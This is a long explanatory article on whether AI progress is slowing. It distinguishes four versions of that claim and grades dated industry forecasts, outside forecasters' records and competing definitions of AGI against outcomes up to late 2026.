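# Is AI progress slowing, measured against the industry's promises of AGI and economic automation?

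## Four claims behind "AI is slowing down"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that ordinarily require human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a computer program. Since OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most public argument about AI has been about how quickly one kind, the large language model, is improving. The companies that build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the range of intellectual tasks, and some of their leaders have said it is only a few years away. In late 2024 and again in August 2025, much of the press concluded that progress was stalling. But people who say that AI is slowing down can mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

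### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person. After the network makes a prediction, the algorithm measures how wrong it was and adjusts the weights to make the next one slightly less wrong.

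In pretraining, the developer runs this procedure over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and the model predicts the next word fragment at each point. Predicting well requires some knowledge of grammar, facts, and how arguments and programs usually go, so the weights come to encode a good deal of this knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts this stage at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

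Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, mainly through reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the better ones. The scores may come from people, who mark the answers they prefer. For a verifiable task, they can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks are cheap, and a developer can repeat them as often as the computing budget allows.

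A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube, then explained away the misfit line by line. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settled on the coffee bean. Generating this intermediate text takes computing power each time the model is used. The industry uses the term "inference scaling" for using more computing power at this stage instead of to train a bigger model.

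An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. It needs a harness, which is software that gives the model memory, a web browser or a place to run code, and passes the result of each step back to it.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) scored 44% and GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 86%, a gain of 42 points. GPT-5 (August 2025) could gain at most 14 more, so progress would seem to have stalled to anyone looking only at MMLU. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025), the newsletter piece that gives these figures, compares them with results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A late-2023 version of GPT-4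 solved 2.8% of those problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

### What each claim says, and what would support it

The phrase "AI is slowing down" can mean any of four things. The first, and the only one that is strictly a slowdown, is that capability (what a system can do under given conditions) is improving more slowly than before. The second is that capability is still rising but will not reach the levels companies promised by the dates they gave. The third is that test scores are going up without bringing general intelligence any closer. The fourth is that AI is growing more capable while output, wages and jobs hardly change.

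To show that progress has slowed, a critic needs measurements on the same scale from at least three dates, because two dates give only one rate. One disappointing release is not enough. The scale must also leave room for higher scores, and the comparison must account for the time between models. The most careful recent attempt, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), fits an S-shaped curve to data from METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI can complete. The curve steepens until an inflection point, then flattens. The paper places that point for base models just after the release of o1-preview, expects the one for reasoning ability soon, and predicts a plateau, which is a claim about the rate that later measurements can refute.

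A missed date is easier to establish. It requires a promise specific enough to be proved wrong and a check of what the technology can do on the promised date. How fast capability rose in the meantime is irrelevant, and a miss may be due more to a bad forecast than to slow progress.

The dispute over general intelligence is about what the scores mean. The useful evidence is whether a model that improves at the tasks it trained on also improves at tasks unlike them. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, reviewed early results for o1 in December 2024. The gains over ordinary language models were large in mathematics, physics and the law-school admission test, smaller in biology and econometrics, and negligible in English. That pattern fits the view that training on problems with checkable answers mostly improves performance on problems of that kind, but it doesn't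 prove it, since a person who spent a year on mathematics would show much the same profile. A model may also have met the test questions in its training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the causes of an "evaluation gap", its term for how unreliably tests predict performance in real settings. New questions of an unfamiliar kind are a much better test, and steady gains on those would count heavily against the claim.

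Benchmarks can't settle whether economic effects follow, because the evidence for that is in firms' output and costs, and in wages and employment. Narayanan and colleagues call the link from capability to real-world usefulness "extremely weak" because someone has to build a product around the model, and people and organisations then have to adopt it. A model may also be able to do a task, but not reliably enough for people to stop checking its work (they ask the reader to imagine a food delivery app that works 80% of the time). Most of the technology behind the web existed by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another decade or two to realise its potential. Economic effects could therefore keep growing for years even if capability stood still.

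A made-up example shows how the claims differ. A system scores 50 on a test and gains 10 points a year, and its maker has promised a score of 100 in three years. After three years it scores 80, so the promise has failed even though progress hasn't slowed. Keeping the promise would have taken nearly 17 points a year. At 10 points a year, the system will reach 100 after five years, two years late.

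With other numbers, each of the remaining claims can be the only true one. In every row below, the system starts at 50, and the promise is that it will reach 100 after three years. "Unfamiliar problems" are unlike anything in the training or the test.

| Score after one, two and three years | Promise | Unfamiliar problems | Firms' output | The only true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80 | Broken | Improvement | Rises | Capability misses the promised date |
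| 75, 90, 100 | Kept | Improvement | Rises | The rate of improvement has fallen |
| 67, 83, 100 | Kept | No improvement | Rises | Scores rise without more general intelligence |
| 67, 83, 100 | Kept | Improvement | Flat | Economic effects do not follow |

The system that goes from 50 to 75, 90 and 100 gains 25 points, then 15, then 10, so its progress slows every year but it still reaches 100 on time. On a real test, the shrinking gains might only reflect saturation, because a score can't pass 100. The example assumes that each point represents the same amount of improvement, which real benchmarks rarely guarantee. Economic output can rise without any improvement on unfamiliar problems, because a narrow tool such as a spreadsheet can be worth a lot of money. Output can also stay flat despite a highly capable system if, for instance, the law requires a person to do the work.

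### The scaling reports of late 2024

The first big wave of slowdown claims was about pretraining. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI described scaling laws, which say that language models improve predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the computing power. Companies spent accordingly. Within about a week in November 2024, three news organisations reported that this kind of scaling was producing smaller gains. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes all three. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, beat earlier ones by a much smaller margin than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

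Bloomberg's story, which TechCentral republished as *Trouble ahead?* (2024), gave the most detail. Orion fell short on coding questions it hadn't trained on. Google's next Gemini model performed below internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus improved on its predecessor by less than it should have, given its size and cost. "The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit," Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told the reporters.

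These reports were evidence that one way of improving models had become less productive, and that the results had disappointed people inside the companies. They were weak evidence about the overall rate of progress, since a developer who gains less from a bigger pretraining run can make up the difference elsewhere. Many readers drew much broader conclusions. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a commentary from Georgetown University's law school, saw mounting evidence that the era of explosive growth might be ending. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, went further in a short post, *CONFIRMED*. He declared that language models had reached diminishing returns, dismissed the idea that scaling would turn them into AGI as a fantasy, and predicted that profits would be elusive. Marcus had a separate argument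 for each point. For example, he argued that price wars would keep revenue low, and that systems built on the statistics of language had no principled cure for making things up. But the news about Orion was direct evidence only of diminishing returns.

Others read the same reports more narrowly. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had held extremely high expectations, up to a model that could already write a PhD thesis. Sevilla also noted that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3, with about 100 times the computing power, and that only 19 months had passed since GPT-4. Another hundredfold step might need a million chips, more than any known cluster then had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that there was no wall. Booth noted that the big companies needed investors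 to believe in scaling, while Sutskever's much smaller company stood to gain if scaling failed.

In December Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not a neutral party either, gave probably the fairest short verdict. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted it on his blog. Clark granted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But companies could now also increase the computing power a model uses after training, and Clark thought progress had, if anything, sped up.

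### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. Within days, Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The computer scientist Cal Newport's New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) presented it as the latest product to suggest that progress had stalled. In a shorter version on his own site, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argued that pretraining had produced the great leaps, and that once it faltered, companies turned to refining the models they already had. The result, he wrote, was better scores on particular benchmarks without the earlier jumps in practical ability. Newport also quotes Marcus as saying that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

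That is a fairly serious argument about narrow gains and usefulness, but it doesn't measure the rate of progress. The launch also confused people's impressions, because the name GPT-5 covered several models and OpenAI's software chose among them. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 topped an independent ranking at its highest setting but placed below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

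Obsolete objected that reviewers were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they remembered GPT-4 against much older technology. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Obsolete still allowed that GPT-5 might mark a relative slowdown after an extraordinary stretch, which is a much weaker claim than that AI has hit a wall. In July 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* placed GPT-5 squarely on the existing trend. Stronger models followed GPT-5 within months, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which Wiblin calls the key breakthrough for agents.

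## What AI companies promised, and how their dates have held up

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, though Altman said the company might totally fail. This is about as close to a promise as AI companies come, because OpenAI specified what it meant to build and by when, but someone still has to judge whether it has succeeded. Most of the famous dates in AI are looser, and treating them all as promises would judge some speakers unfairly and others much too kindly.

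Forecasts that give probabilities have to be checked in batches, to see whether the percentages match how often the events happen. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance hasn't made a mistake if it happens, since one in five such events should. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them.

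A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of forecasting how a Democratic election win would change the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score that forecast. Some AI forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and that condition could well fail. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), describes pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after a security incident.

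Other statements can't be contradicted by events because they include no date. In early 2025, Altman wrote that he was "confident" OpenAI knew how to build AGI, which *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites as an example of the industry's most dramatic claim. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Altman saw AGI "coming into view".

Whether a prediction can fail sometimes depends on a single verb. In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". This can't fail, because it sets no latest date. Five months later, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, which will be wrong if they haven't arrived by then.

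### Nine dated statements

The statements below come from five companies or their heads: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia), March 2024 | Within five years, AI will do well on any test people set it | 2029 | Not yet due |
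| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" "could come as early as 2026" | No latest date; Anthropic later said late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, though "may" leaves some room |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
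| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), March 2025 | AGI in five to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | May 2030 at the latest | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |

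Only four of the nine promises had come due by December 2026, which is too few for a percentage to mean much. Companies also missed three of them in different ways.

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code is the clearest. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, estimated that about six months later AI was writing roughly 40% of all code generated and 20% to 25% of the code that went into finished products. Mowshowitz, who had said in March 2025 that he would bet against Amodei, thought the models of that spring weren't good enough and would have needed more time to spread even if they had been. A commentator in *2025 in AI predictions* also thought Amodei was probably wrong but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was fairly high. Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure already held inside Anthropic, so part of the argument is over whose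 code to count, which his original forecast didn't specify. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on a small website, also records Amodei's forecast that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year, which is harder to grade because of the "may".

Part of Altman's forecast held up, since agents joined one line of work, programming, in 2025. By that September, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But the forecast also included a material change in what companies produce, and Claude Code's sales are not evidence of that.

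Musk's statement was about capability alone, so slow adoption by customers doesn't excuse it. According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Musk has since moved AGI to the next year "again" and has faced no consequences for the earlier misses. The complaint is fair. A company that is raising money benefits from an early date as soon as its leader announces it, while any harm from missing the date comes later, if at all. Hassabis's longer dates look more sober, but a forecast for 2035 also can't be shown to have missed before then.

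OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had its research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The claim may still be true, and OpenAI did publish some unflattering figures, including that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months. But "under human direction" allows any amount of intervention, so the definition was easy to satisfy. The goal for March 2028, an automated researcher, will be harder to meet just by defining it loosely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes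 it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

Amodei's warning about office jobs covers the period up to 2030. It had little support in the data by mid-2026, when Hamel and Zanini cited a review that found few signs of economy-wide job losses from AI.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the same outcomes for Musk's and Altman's forecasts and for Amodei's forecast on code. It is published by AI Forecast Ledger, a small site that logs prominent predictions and has two AI models check its grades. By early September 2026 the site had settled five forecasts and marked four as missed. The exception was a bet, not made by any company leader, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

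The site's remaining miss is from 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The grade depends heavily on AI Forecast Ledger's rule, which was to count American radiologists. Their number rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which is good evidence that hospitals still needed them but hardly evidence about whether software reads scans better than they do, as Hinton also predicted.

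### Altman's admission

In August 2026 Altman conceded much of this. "I think I was wrong about a few things," he told the podcaster David Senra, as quoted in TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). One was the economy, which he said "just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way. He agreed with Senra's example of people who kept renting films from Blockbuster after Netflix had begun posting DVDs to their homes. Altman called this inertia good in many ways, because it would make the transition smoother and slower, but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

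This admission is about economic effects, not capability. The explanation also suits someone who sells the product, since it attributes the delay to customers' habits. Customers may have a better reason to keep their old tools, such as the unreliability of agents. If inertia is the main obstacle, firms that did change how they work should show large gains, so their results would help tell the two explanations apart.

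TechSpot calls Altman's account debatable and cites a survey in which 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. That growth doesn't look much like inertia, although using a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a company around agents. Inertia fits the miss in Altman's own forecast about companies' output and partly fits the miss in Amodei's about code, but it doesn't fit Musk's at all.

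### How outsiders' forecasts compare

If the leaders were too early, the people who thought them deluded were, on the whole, no closer to the truth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd is a writer whom many readers accused of falling for the companies' hype after arguing in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility.

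Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). The panel is a useful comparison because its members mostly disbelieved the companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so Todd's own forecasts can be scored too.

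| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, on software tasks | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
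| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | Surveyed AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected models to score 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Models were at 53% by the end of 2025.

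A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had guessed six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

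The worst misses were in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 survey behind the 2054 date. The survey went to people who had published at leading AI conferences. In September 2026, OpenAI published its system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions with a million-dollar prize for each. LEAP's experts had been bolder, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, with a July 2025 prediction that Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

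A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so the researchers hadn't ruled out 2026. Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The even-odds date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation. The surveys are some evidence of researchers' attitudes, but their dates deserve little weight when two such similar questions produce answers 69 years apart.

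Todd gives two reasons for getting forecasts wrong. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so Todd often forecast a result halfway between the older trend and the newer one. The newer trend continued. Todd had also misread the early part of a growth curve. When a score grows by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who sees it as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

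The leaders, by contrast, were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But if six months becomes 18, progress is a third as fast as promised, which is a large error for a firm that planned its hiring around the promise. Allowing three times as long would move the deadline for Amodei's forecast about code from September 2025 to September 2026, and whether it came true would still depend on whose code counts. The rule doesn't help with distant dates either, since it would extend Hassabis's ten years to 30.

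Even so, some outsiders missed by more in the other direction, expecting slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to take more than four years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, getting there in 2030. It reached 94% in about 13 months.

### How far to trust Todd's scoring

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and scored them, and the result vindicates an article that people had mocked. But Todd didn't write the panel's questions and is frank about the misses. The bigger problem is that the results depend on what was being forecast. Todd gave ranges for five of the measures, and three of the outcomes fell within them. Both misses were test scores. Revenue and the use of AI at work fell within Todd's ranges, and the revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies together by the end of 2026, may even prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters also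 correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So the evidence that "almost everyone underestimated" AI is strongest for tests, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is fairly good for revenue, but the claim doesn't hold for the rest of the economy.

The accuracy of forecasts also depends on the period they cover. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a separate survey and found the median forecasts for that year mostly about right. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use. But they predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified and models reached 81%, so progress there was slower than expected. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress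 in 2026* adds that the same forecasters guessed too low on revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Todd's findings therefore come partly from forecasts that extended into 2026 and partly from the choice of forecasters, since these respondents expected slightly more of AI by the end of 2025 than Todd's panel expected by the end of 2026.

LEAP's "experts" also come from several fields. *Wave 2* (2025), which included the question about Millennium Prize Problems, surveyed 277 of them, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 people who worked at policy think tanks. Their median therefore doesn't represent the view of the people who build the systems.

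But earlier, independent evidence supports Todd's general conclusion. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants had underestimated how well AI would do on three well-known tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, and superforecasters had underestimated it most. A good record of forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't transfer well to AI, probably because it rewards betting on little change, which usually works.

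None of this settles when AGI will come. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050. Their demanding definition requires an AI that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress on mathematics tests may well be underestimating it here too, but we can't tell from the tests by how much.

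### Forecasters who overtook themselves

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, is a careful forecaster and far from a sceptic about AI progress, but a forecast Cotra made on 14 January 2026 still looked too low within weeks. It predicted the longest software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 at the 80th. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, managed about five hours. The older trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra had added a little in case progress had sped up.

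In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. No one had yet measured 24 hours, so the forecast was still open, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged that ten more months at that pace would take AI well past it, and revised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. It rested on few long tasks, and people had often guessed how long those would take rather than timing them. Cotra relied more on a count of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 could do 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026. If it can't, nobody will be able to score the revised forecast properly.

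The AI Futures Project has a longer record. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had written a scenario in 2021 that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. *AI 2027* laid out the path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were later than the scenario's.

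*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written in February by two of the scenario's co-authors, found that quantifiable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, and Todd, in October, gave a range of 70% to 90%. Progress varied a lot between measures. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 Anthropic's was around $65 billion, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest AI company.

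The newsletter Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection. The scenario depends on AI speeding up the software side of AI research, and by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, that speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The newsletter argued that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so the later figures started from a lower base. That is reasonable, but it also means they had misjudged the quantity that mattered most to their scenario when they wrote it.

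Their expected dates moved later and then earlier again. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. By 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out, all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

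The largest single reason was a study of Anthropic by METR. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's "guess" was that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. An effect that large would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario.

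This argument relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same arithmetic leaves almost no acceleration to attribute to AI. METR also concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but it left the evidence for that out of the public version of its report. Lifland and colleagues did try several other methods, mostly extending recent trends, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. They published in a hurry and say the post may contain modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Their forecast is informed and specific and deserves to be taken seriously, but they moved their dates this far in three months and could easily move them again.

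Even at the end of 2027, outsiders may struggle to say whether the forecast came true. It defines the arrival of the superhuman researcher roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to rely on a company's own account of what it would do.

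## Whether higher test scores show general intelligence

People looking at much the same scores for GPT-6 Astra disagreed about whether it was AGI. When OpenAI released the model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) noted that Brockman had not claimed that Astra had passed a test for AGI, and called the model "proto-AGI". The consultancy Forrester published *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, declined to call Astra AGI, even though the model had just scored 99.9% on the group's newest test.

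### Four definitions applied to one model

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is about jobs, so exam and puzzle scores can't settle whether a model meets it. OpenAI has a test based on tasks from real occupations, called GDPval, but reported no GDPval result for Astra. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's test scores treated whether the model meets the standard as an open question. Forrester sets a much lower bar. Its "competent AGI" works in a specific domain under close supervision, can keep working for days, and notices gaps in its own knowledge but can't reliably fill them. A system that needs close supervision isn't highly autonomous, so Forrester's AGI wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition even if its work were excellent.

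*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by level instead of classifying them as AGI or not. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult. The higher levels are the 90th percentile of skilled adults, the 99th, and better than everyone. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest level, so by its definitions a weak form of AGI has existed for years. Astra is surely much higher, but how much higher depends on which tasks are included, and the paper left that choice to others.

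In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories because neither kept what it learned in one conversation for the next. A model that got zero there and full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90%. Astra can keep notes during a long job and search its earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking such workarounds for the ability they replace.

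*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests. He argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns skills, rather than how many it has. On this definition, a fast learner that knows no medicine could still be AGI. A system with a huge collection of separately trained skills could meet OpenAI's definition but not this one.

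### How a score can rise without generality

The argument that higher benchmark scores don't show progress towards AGI has three premises. Tests sample a narrow range of tasks, mostly ones with answers a computer can check. Developers train their models for those tasks. And skill at tasks a model has trained on is not the same as the ability to learn new ones. If all three premises are right, scores can rise for years without models getting closer to general intelligence.

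The underlying worry is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares bad intelligence tests to measuring happiness by how often a person smiles each day. It argues that a bad measure can be worse than none, because people count smiles instead of thinking about happiness.

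Exams for people, like tests for AI models, cover only a sample of tasks. Employers still learn something from a school-leaver's marks, since people who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that this is also true of models to some extent. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test for which OpenAI listed both, and the tests had little in common. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1 for transcribing printed string quartets, from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work.

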